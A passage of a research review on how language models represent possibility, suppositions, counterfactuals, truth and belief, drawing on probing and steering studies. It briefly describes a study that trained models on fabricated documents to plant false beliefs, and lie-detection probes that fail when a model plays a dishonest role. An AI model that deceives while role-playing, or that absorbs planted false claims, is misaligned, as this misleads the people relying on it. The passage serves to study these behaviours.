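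Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in the same order as models got larger, from early layers to late ones, and over the training of OLMo 2 7B. The models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

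### Borderline cases

People often disagree about what is possible. Some say that cleaning a floor with a hat is impossible, for example, while others say it is just unlikely. To see whether activations reflect this disagreement, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by three numbers, its projections onto the vectors for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from those numbers what share of people would choose each category, and tested it on sentences left out of its training. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

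| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The language model placed borderline sentences between the clear ones, and the regression, which had learned from people's answers, converted those positions into percentages. In Brown University's announcement, Lepori attributes the percentages to the models, saying that they assigned a probability of about 50% when people were evenly split.

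Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with people's ratings of other properties. The probable–improbable vector correlates closely with how likely people think an event is. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlates with how easily they can picture it, which fits an old philosophical idea that conceiving of something means being able to imagine it. The improbable–impossible vector is harder to interpret because it correlates with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of imagining and grammaticality.

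It is also unclear whether models represent logical impossibility the same way as physical impossibility. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A probe separated coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Classifiers that used only the words stayed near chance. But the model labelled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee declines to call this a representation of impossibility, partly because a square circle and "this sentence is false" are incoherent in different ways. All the coherent statements were also written as controls, so the probe may have detected some other feature they share.

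### A first attempt at steering

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence what a model writes. They multiplied a vector by five and added it to the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma's completions of "Someone fed the child with a" included a spoon and a bottle of milk. They included a song and a video game when the model was steered towards the impossible, and a smile when it was steered towards the inconceivable. Steering didn't always work, as Llama still described someone hitting a ball with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable.

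They describe this evidence as preliminary. They measured the effect by calculating the probability that the unsteered model assigned to each completion. The completions became less probable in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, but their other experiments showed this kind of probability to be unreliable. They also compared steering only with no steering, and adding a random vector of the same length might have produced strange completions too.

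### Possible and actual

None of these experiments tests whether a model registers that an event happened. Chilling a drink with ice is probable whether someone did it or planned to and then cancelled. The sentences that Lepori and colleagues quote from the collection they used to build their vectors are all plain past-tense reports, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." If both sentences in every pair present the event as having happened, subtracting one activation from the other should remove most of whatever the model represents about occurrence, leaving a direction for possibility rather than occurrence.

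To separate the two, an experiment would need four kinds of sentence:

| | Said to have happened | Said not to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A: Someone chilled the drink using ice. | B: Nobody chilled the drink using ice. |
| Impossible | C: Someone chilled the drink using fire. | D: Nobody chilled the drink using fire. |

A truthful account of the real world never contains sentences like C, because anything that happens must be possible. Possibility and occurrence therefore tend to go together in ordinary text, and a probe trained on such text could confuse them. An experimenter can avoid this by writing equal numbers of all four kinds. If each letter stands for the average activation for its kind of sentence, the two directions are:

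possibility = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

occurrence = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

Lepori and colleagues' vectors correspond only to A − C. One could first check whether A − C also separates B from D, and whether A − B, the occurrence vector, also separates C from D. One could then add the occurrence vector to the model's representation of sentence B. This should change the model's answer to "Did anyone chill the drink using ice?" but not its answer to "Can ice chill a drink?"

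The sentences in B and D would need to use *failed to*, *planned to* and *cancelled* as well as *nobody*, or the vector might only capture negation. Since the sentences in C are bound to be false and those in D true, the experiment would also have to rule out the possibility that the vector tracks whether a sentence is true of the world.

No one seems to have published this experiment, but researchers have tried to separate plausibility from other properties in similar ways, and they largely succeeded with grammaticality. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained to recognise grammatical sentences using only plausible examples. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 percentage points on implausible sentences.

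Models had much more trouble separating logical validity from plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models classified valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions were true or false in the real world. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly classified all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions.

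In Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 14B, the two models examined most closely, the difference vectors for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, the similarity to validity was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility vector also changed the models' judgements of validity, and vice versa. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 61% to 93% even though the vectors remained similar, so a model can often give the right answer despite the overlap.

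If occurrence and possibility overlap in the same way, a model might be too quick to assume that a routine event took place and to doubt a report of a strange one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found a related pattern in what models learn from training, rather than in how they read a document. The researchers trained models on made-up documents that presented false claims as fact. Adding a notice that the documents were false reduced the models' belief in the most outlandish claims, but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. The cancelled meetings, payments and database moves in ordinary documents are nearly all plausible, so a model can't use plausibility to tell that they never happened.

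## Reasoning inside a supposition

A reader who supposes that the team moved the database can conclude that the logs would be on the new server, but not that they are there. This takes two skills, drawing a conclusion from the supposition and not mistaking that conclusion for fact, and a language model can have one without the other. It may keep answering from remembered facts when a user asks it to set them aside, or it may reason well from a premise but keep treating the premise as true afterward.

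### If cats were vegetarians

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested both skills in five early models. They took short texts from psychology experiments, generated more than 10,000 others on the same pattern, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two endings, such as *fish* and *cabbages*. The table shows how often each model gave *cabbages* the higher probability in the generated texts.

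| Text | Sensible ending | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | MPNet | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because cats are carnivores, people love them. Families would feed cats with… | fish | 30% | 14% | 27% | 16% | 3% |
| If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with… | cabbages | 54% | 34% | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. In reality, families feed cats with… | fish | 52% | 39% | 57% | 58% | 28% |

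Every model chose *cabbages* more often under the supposition that cats were vegetarians. Only GPT-3 clearly went back to answering about real cats after the words "in reality". The other four kept choosing *cabbages* about as often as before, as we would expect if the word *vegetarians* simply raised the probability of vegetables.

GPT-3 also had the strongest preference for the true ending, that cats eat fish, choosing *cabbages* for only 15% of items when given no first sentence. This preference did not stop it from choosing the supposed ending when the text called for it. It was less successful at returning to reality on the texts from the original psychology experiments, where its preference for the supposed ending fell only from 69% to 56%.

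Li, Yu and Ettinger then replaced *cats* with *pets*, so that knowledge about cats could not help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so when the next sentence describes what people actually feed them, *fish* is a better ending than *cabbages*. GPT-3 chose *fish* for 48% of items, compared with 32% when the first sentence used *because* and stated that the pets are vegetarians, so it distinguished *if* from *because* to some extent. But it chose *fish* for 74% of items when there was no first sentence, so the *if* sentence made *fish* a less likely choice even though it implies that the pets eat meat.

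These scores are outdated, since the GPT-3 version dates from 2022 and the other four models are smaller and older. The "in reality" condition is still a good idea, but most later tests of suppositions omit it.

### The Zogloxians

Basmov and colleagues tested a simpler ability, whether a model detects that a sentence is only a supposition. They began with 50 easy questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and paired each with a one-sentence text containing the answer. To keep models from relying on memory, they replaced Wollstonecraft with "the Zogloxians", an invented people. They then rewrote each sentence so that it no longer answered the question. The models had to answer from the text, or reply "None" if it contained no answer.

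| Construction | Example | Right answer to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights | Nearly perfect |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None | Well, apart from Mixtral |
| *Unlikely* and similar | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None | Mostly much worse, especially Llama 2 and Mixtral |
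| Modal verb | The Zogloxians could have fought for women's rights. | None | Very badly, all models |
| Conditional, *if* part | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights… | None | Very badly, all models |
| Conditional, *would* part | If they were part of a progressive society, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None | Very badly, all models |

The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023. Basmov and colleagues found that in 95% of ChatGPT's mistakes on the sentences that called for "None", the model answered as if the sentence were a plain statement. For the example about a progressive society, it answered "Women's rights".

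Some of these errors are worse than others. If a text says that the Zogloxians *could have* fought for women's rights, a careful person might reply "possibly women's rights", but the prompts allowed only words from the text or "None". This restriction may partly explain why modal verbs gave the models so much trouble. It doesn't justify the errors on *would have* sentences, which strongly suggest that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights.

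The researchers then returned to real people and things to see whether stored knowledge would interfere. They used the same constructions with the true sentences about Wollstonecraft and others, and with false versions, such as one in which Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. A model that used only the text would do equally well with true, false and invented content. GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts), Llama 2 and Mixtral came close to that on plain statements, but none of them did on modal and conditional sentences.

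When a hypothetical sentence matched what the models had learned in training, they answered "None" less often, and so made more mistakes than they did with the Zogloxians. When it contradicted what they had learned, most of them answered "None" more often and scored higher. But contradictions also led them to answer "None" to plain statements, where that was wrong, so their correct answers to hypothetical sentences were often due to the contradiction rather than the hypothetical wording. Llama 2 instead gave the learned fact more often. For example, after "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model might name the euro as Germany's currency, which is true but not supported by the text. Such answers made up 22% of all errors on the sentences that contradicted what the models had learned.

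Basmov and colleagues suggest a sequence of decisions that would produce this pattern. A model first determines whether the text contains an answer. If it finds one (perhaps by overlooking *would have*), it compares that answer with its memory, gives it if they match and tends to abstain if they differ. If it finds none, it looks for an answer in memory. They offer this only as a working hypothesis, and they observed only the models' outputs, which could hardly confirm it.

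Telling the models to ignore their own knowledge raised the scores. Asking a follow-up question about whether the text contained evidence for the answer also raised scores for most models. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. None of these prompts eliminated the gap in scores between hypothetical sentences and plain ones. The Zogloxian results are probably more relevant to the documents people give models at work, because no model has prior knowledge of a particular team's database.

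### What would have happened

Answering a question about what *would have* happened also requires taking into account what did happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides this kind of reasoning into three steps. Suppose that moving a database of x terabytes takes y hours, where y = 2x + u. The term u stands for everything else that affects a move on a given night, such as a slow network, and averages zero. One night the team moved one terabyte in five hours. How long would it have taken to move four terabytes that night?

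1. *Abduction*: work out the hidden factor from what happened. If 5 = 2 × 1 + u, then u = 3.
2. *Intervention*: change x to 4 and leave u alone.
3. *Prediction*: calculate the result, y = 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hours.

Someone planning a four-terabyte move for next month doesn't know what u will be, so the best guess is the average, 0, which gives 8 hours. Both numbers are correct, because the planner is asking about some future night, while the *would have* question is about that particular night, including its bad network. Keeping u at 3 is the arithmetical equivalent of staying in the closest possible worlds.

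Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that many tests of "counterfactual" reasoning in language models skip the abduction step. The model is given everything it needs, so it only has to plug new numbers into a formula. To restore the step, the researchers wrote short computer programs that use a hidden random number, r. In one program, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the input x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose the program returned −4 for an input of 10. Then r must be 6, and an input of 20 would have given 120.

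Models did much better when given r. Hiding it cut accuracy by 25–40% for strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the models' written reasoning usually went wrong when they tried to infer r. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. When several values of r fit the observation, an exact match required listing every possible answer, a step the easier version does not involve.

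Training can also reduce this weakness. Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on programs with simple *if* statements. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning improved the models' results on programs of that kind but not on new kinds. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, also improved their results on programs with loops and on word problems, neither of which they had trained on.

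Both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are now well over a year old. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble in a group of models that includes GPT-5. The models often gave template-like answers instead of computing the counterfactual outcome. The newest results come from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 220 open questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.5 scored 65 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56, and three Chinese models scored between 52 and 55.

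The questions have no single right answer, so GPT-5.5's score does not mean that it got a third of them wrong. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the reasoning, which means that the grader and the top-ranked model both came from OpenAI. Half of the score is the share of causal links that the answer spells out clearly enough, whether or not they are true of the world. The other half comes from a list of criteria for each question, including whether the answer stays within the premise. Still, Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes slid back into real-world assumptions, which they call *premise drift*. GPT-5.5's causal links also scored higher on scientific and technical questions (73) than on historical and social ones (57), where there are fewer fixed laws to reason from.

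Neither the programs nor the open questions check whether a model leaves the supposition behind afterwards. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes closer, called *double counterfactual consistency*. A model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. In the database example, it would calculate the time for one terabyte, then for four, then for one again. The first and last answers should match, and this can be checked without knowing the right answer.

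Lin and colleagues ran the consistency test on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, most of the models answered correctly more often than they passed the test. On questions about short computer programs, the reverse was mostly true. Lin and colleagues think the models had memorised many of the word problems, which would let them answer without reasoning. In several of the failures they examined, the model made the change correctly but undid it wrongly. One small Llama model restated the supposition when it should have removed it.

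Sampling new answers until the first and last agreed took about four attempts on average and improved most of the models' results on word problems with an added condition. The effect on altered programming questions was mixed.

Passing this test is only weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning. The model writes all three answers in one response, so the first is in its context when it writes the third, and it could copy it. It can also pass with a wrong second answer, because returning to one terabyte does not require a correct answer for four. And ordinary word problems have no hidden factor to infer, so the test again does not measure abduction. Failing does show that something went wrong in entering or leaving the supposition.

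Models that write out their reasoning can take Pearl's steps one at a time. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning* (a different paper from the one about cats), studied whether a network can also do this internally, before it produces a word. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed pairs of x and y that followed a rule y = βx + u, with the same β throughout but a new u for each pair. The sequence then pointed back to one of the pairs and gave a different x, and the network had to supply the y that would have gone with it.

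The trained networks could do this, and did better the more pairs they saw. But the result does not show that they went through abduction as a separate step. Miller and colleagues prove that such problems reduce to a calculation on numbers the network has already seen:

new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

For the database move, that is 5 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 11. The hidden factor cancels out, so a network can reach 11 without representing u = 3.

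The same experiments give a first hint of which components matter for this task. A transformer layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP processes each token separately. Networks with only MLPs never beat a constant guess, which was inevitable because without attention the last token has no access to the earlier numbers. A more informative comparison used eight *attention heads*, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Eight layers with one head each did better than a single layer with eight, which suggests that the task needs several operations in sequence. More varied training data also helped. These results show what the architecture can learn when researchers train it for exactly this task, but not how a chatbot interprets "would have".

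### When a premise competes with a remembered fact

In ordinary language, the answer given in the earlier text may differ from the one the model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simple prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether the next word was *Google*, from the premise, or *Apple*, from memory. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, favoured the premise in 96% of cases, and Pythia 6.9B did so in about 70%.

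To see what each component contributed, the researchers converted its output into scores for the two words and subtracted:

Δ = score for *Google* − score for *Apple*

A positive Δ means the component supports the premise, and a negative Δ means it supports the remembered fact. Early layers had almost no effect. In later layers, attention mattered more than the MLPs, and a few heads mattered more than all the rest. Several heads in the second half of GPT-2 copied *Google* from the premise. Two heads in its last two layers opposed this copying and accounted for about 70% of all the opposition in the network.

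Those two heads drew mainly on *Google*, the same word that the copying heads used, and lowered its score. The remembered fact, *Apple*, gained on the premise mostly because of this reduction. One would have expected the heads to retrieve *Apple* instead, perhaps by drawing on the word *iPhone*.

Ortu and colleagues tested this by intervening on the heads. They changed only two attention values in GPT-2, multiplying each head's attention to the premise's answer by five, and the share of answers from memory rose from 4% to 50%. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the work and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

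| Model | Intervention | Answers from memory, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Boost two heads that suppress the premise | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | Switch the same two heads off | 4% | 0.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Boost three heads that suppress the premise | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Switch off the main head that copies the premise, or boost two that favour the fact | 15% | 22% |

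The main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia, despite a flaw in the original data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model already completed correctly, but GPT-2's top answer was the true one for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues removed the others and got similar results. The effect was far weaker in Llama, perhaps because the computation is spread over more attention heads, or because the scoring method, which is less reliable for some models, missed the important ones.

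When the repeated sentence in the prompt was replaced with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 answered from memory 50% of the time, up from 5%, without any intervention. Much of its apparent acceptance of the premise therefore came from a tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way both times. The word "Redefine" also had little effect. When it was replaced with "Fact Check" or "Review", which don't ask for a supposition, the answer still followed the premise at least 96% of the time.

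Combining the question with the boosted heads brought the figure to 94%, counting only answers that were either the premise or the fact. But more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts now produced some other word. That fits the idea that these heads suppress the premise rather than recall the fact, since lowering the score of *Google* does not by itself raise the score of *Apple*.

The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and in many of these the product's name reveals the maker, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". With the two heads boosted, the model usually answered from memory on cars, computers and internet services, but it still usually followed the premise on every other subject. Anyone trying to control how much a model relies on its input by adjusting a few heads would need different heads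 for different topics, and might not find any in Llama.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) later found suppression in a related setting, the effect of *not* on a model's next word. Some heads and MLP neurons suppress the original answer, while others promote the right category of answer or a particular alternative. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used synthetic biographies to study conflicts between two facts learned in training, where there is no premise to suppress. Interventions on 30 selected heads succeeded for between 84% (Qwen3 4B) and 99% (OPT 2.7B) of the biographies. *Mechanist* (2026) describes heads in Pythia 2.8B that matter for separating world knowledge from beliefs that a text attributes to someone.

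None of these studies explains how a model *supposes* something. A head that copies *Google* from an earlier sentence could do the same whether that sentence was a supposition, a correction or a lie. Researchers could investigate this by combining Ortu and colleagues' interventions with the "in reality" test from the vegetarian cats example. After "If Google had developed the iPhone", a model should use *Google* for what would have followed, and return to *Apple* once the text turns to reality. If the suppressing heads became active only at that turn, and switching them off made the model use *Google* in its answer about reality, they would be part of what stops a supposition from affecting such answers.

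## True in the world, true in a story, believed by someone

"Peter Pan can fly" is false in the world but true in the story. "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer" can be true whether or not the key is there. These sentences state what a story contains or what a person believes. Like "if Google had developed the iPhone", they concern a situation that may differ from the actual one, but they don't require the reader to suppose anything.

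Logicians treat phrases such as "in the story" and "Anna thinks that" as *operators*. An operator turns one sentence into another whose truth depends on a different set of possible worlds. "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer" is true if the key is in the drawer in every world that fits Anna's beliefs. The actual world may not be one of these, so the key may really be somewhere else. The worlds that fit what Anna *knows* always include the actual one, so "Anna knows the key is in the drawer" implies that it is there. For "in the story", the relevant worlds are those where things happen as told in the story. Speakers usually drop this operator when the context makes it obvious, so "Peter Pan can fly" looks like a plain statement of fact.

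A sentence can stack several operators, and their order matters. Let D stand for "the key is in the drawer".

| Sentence | With operators | Where is the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks the key is in the drawer. | Anna-thinks(D) | Open |
| In the film, the key is in the drawer. | Film(D) | In the drawer, but only in the film |
| In the film, Ben thinks the key is in the drawer. | Film(Ben-thinks(D)) | Open, even in the film |
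| Ben thinks that in the film the key is in the drawer. | Ben-thinks(Film(D)) | Open, since Ben may misremember the film |

Ben is a character in the third sentence and a viewer in the fourth, though the words are nearly the same.

### Truth directions

Many researchers have looked for a *truth direction*, a direction in a model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They find it with a difference vector or a simple probe, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that such probes pick up something the model has learned. Their probes perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in Llama 3.1 8B, but the same kinds of probe did little or no better than chance after they replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

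Early probes often failed on negated sentences. After training on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", a probe might rate "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann reported this failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and attributed it to the probing methods. One possible explanation is that the probes detected only whether words belong together, as *Paris* and *France* do. Such a probe would get every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong.

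Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that truth takes up two directions in the activations, not one. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

h = m + τ(g + p·s)

Here m is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The direction s also separates them, but the other way round in negated sentences. A probe that sees only affirmative sentences in training finds g + s. True and false negated sentences differ by 2(g − s), and the probe measures this difference as

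2(g + s)·(g − s) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²)

If s is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, s cancels out of the average and g remains.

Bao and colleagues suspected that the problem lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Any score above 0.5 counted as a pass. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They passed on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned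 version of that model. The pass mark was low, but the trend suggests that the two directions interfere less in more capable models.

The researchers also tested sentences joined by *and* or *or* on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on single statements did better than chance on both, but on three of the six topics they did notably worse with *or*. A sentence like "Paris is in France or cows are birds" is true although half of it is false, so a probe can't classify it correctly by adding up how true the parts seem.

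### Truth in the world or truth in the context

A probe that works on sentences about Paris may be detecting either what is true in the world or what is true in the situation the text describes, since the two are the same for these sentences.

Bao and colleagues found some evidence that their probes also work for truth relative to a given text. Probes trained on single factual statements could detect whether an answer fitted a passage in the prompt, and whether a summary fitted a news article. But the passages came from collections about real science and events, so an answer that fitted the passage was usually also true of the world. The researchers also put five worked examples before a question. Making three of them wrong hardly affected the probes, which suggests that the probes rated the last answer and not the general truthfulness of the text before it.

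Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured what happens to the truth direction when a model receives relevant text. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, with claims about geography, politics, science, films and company law. For each claim, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, and recorded the activation just before the first word of the answer. They subtracted the activation for the false answer from the one for the true answer, once with context and once without:

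v = h(true answer) − h(false answer)

The angle between the two versions of v shows how far the context has turned it. In every model, the two versions were almost at right angles in the early layers, and the angle shrank in the middle layers. In Llama and Mistral, it was smallest around layer 15. After that, the angle either stayed level or grew again.

Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with what it had learned. In Llama's last layer, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. An agreeing passage turned it about as far as random text did, or up to 10 degrees less. The contrast was weaker in the two smaller models.

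The experiment shows that a contradicting passage changes how a model represents the choice between supporting a claim and refuting it, but it can't show which answer the model then treats as true. Each angle compares two vectors for the same claim, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" for that claim would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the angle and the model's output probabilities.

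Fiction gives a clearer test, because truth in the story and truth in the world come apart. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, wrote true and false statements of five types:

| Type | True example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
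| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. For most of the five types of statement, the prompt showed a user asking for a fact, followed by the statement as the model's reply. Probes trained on any one type scored above 0.95 on that type and also did well on the other four. A probe trained on facts like the boiling point of water therefore rates "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly". A direction that tracked only truth in the world would not do this, since nobody called Peter Pan can fly. The direction seems to track something closer to what a well-informed speaker would say, with "in the story" left unspoken. Familiarity may explain part of the result, because true statements about famous characters appear in many more texts than false ones.

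Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that work for only some types of statement. They trained a probe on all the data, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. They removed five directions common to all types, then three common to every type except ethical, then six common to definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Each type still had its own directions, which were accurate on that type and close to chance on the others. So the model represents "Peter Pan can fly" partly as it represents ordinary facts and partly in a way specific to fiction.

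They also tested whether the directions influence the model's behaviour, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one type widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the most general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The questions were all about the real world, so we don't know whether the fiction-specific directions affect answers about fiction.

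The probes failed when the model was playing a role. In one test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement was then the expected reply, and the researchers counted it as honest. Probes trained on the five ordinary types scored only about 0.55. A probe trained on the role-play and tested on ordinary statements scored about 0.28, so it mostly had them backwards. Both scores should have been high if the model's truth direction had simply flipped to suit the role, and close to zero if it had kept tracking what is true in the world. The scores fit neither account. They also differ from the results of the "opposite day" experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, where the readings did flip, though in a longer conversation and a different model.

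Statements about one situation may also disturb a model's judgement about another. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They asked the models whether statements about the real world, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. Then they asked again after giving the models 100 statements that were either fictional ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or invented ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They counted the true statements that each model called true the first time but not the second.

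| Statements placed before the question | Cities no longer called true (median) | Word definitions no longer called true (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those true in their story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, spelled like real names and words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Familiar fiction disrupted the models' judgments less than unfamiliar inventions did. Models may recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and disregard it, but they have no way to tell what situation Norminsk belongs to. The prompt didn't label either kind as fiction, and answering "neither true nor false" counted as no longer accepting a true statement, so some of these models may only have become more cautious.

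Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, where the figures stayed below 8%. They interpret the two versions as supporting the same conclusion. In the probe version, the model read each statement on its own, and the researchers changed only the labels they used to train the probe. The low figures show that a probe can learn to count Bikini Bottom as true without losing many real cities, but they are little evidence of how 100 strange sentences affect a model's activations. The gap between 8% and 50% therefore doesn't mean that the models were stable inside and unstable in their answers.

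### Belief, knowledge and fact

The simplest test of how a model handles belief is whether it can repeat what someone believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, put 500 true sentences and 500 slightly altered false ones into 13 templates and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. One template, which Nguyen and Salim later used, was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The models got 92.1% right when p was true and 54.4% when it was false. When the belief belonged to James or Mary instead of the user, accuracy was 80.7%.

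For example, after a user said they believed that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether the user believed this. The same model had trouble with the belief that Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was true but too recent for GPT-4o to have learned.

One possible explanation for the gap between "I" and "James" is how people use "I believe" in conversation. "I believe the meeting is at three" is usually a cautious way of saying that the meeting is at three, so a helpful reply is about the meeting. A model that has learned this habit will check whether the claim is true when the user says "I believe", and will be less inclined to check it when the belief is James's. This would also explain why Nguyen and Salim's models did better when told not to fact-check.

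*Know* is factive, so models should treat it differently from *believe*. When a true sentence came after "I know that", models confirmed it 92.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% when it had no introduction. Suzgun and colleagues consider this a sign that models rely on wording to judge truth, though people also take "I know" as evidence. They found a more serious problem with stacked operators such as "James knows that Mary knows that p", which can be true only if p is true. The models did not apply this rule consistently. All 15 models tested are now old, and the newest commercial models may do much better.

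### Reading a character's belief from activations

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories like the one about Maxi, who puts chocolate in the blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, someone moves it to the green one. The reader knows the chocolate is in the green cupboard, but Maxi will look in the blue one.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral 7B as it processed stories of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises the results for Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Separate probes could recover what the character believes and what has actually happened, so the activations contain both. Steering along the probes' directions also changed the models' performance on such tasks. The "self" in the first paper's title is the all-knowing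 reader, so its "belief" is what is true in the story.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) examined how robust these representations are. Probes recovered characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Rewording the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter barely affected the representation of events as the reader knows them, but it did affect the representation of characters' beliefs. Tests of models' answers commonly show a similar weakness, with small changes to a false-belief story often leading to a wrong answer. Part of the problem therefore arises before the model produces an answer. Editing the activations could improve the answers.

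### How a model looks up a belief

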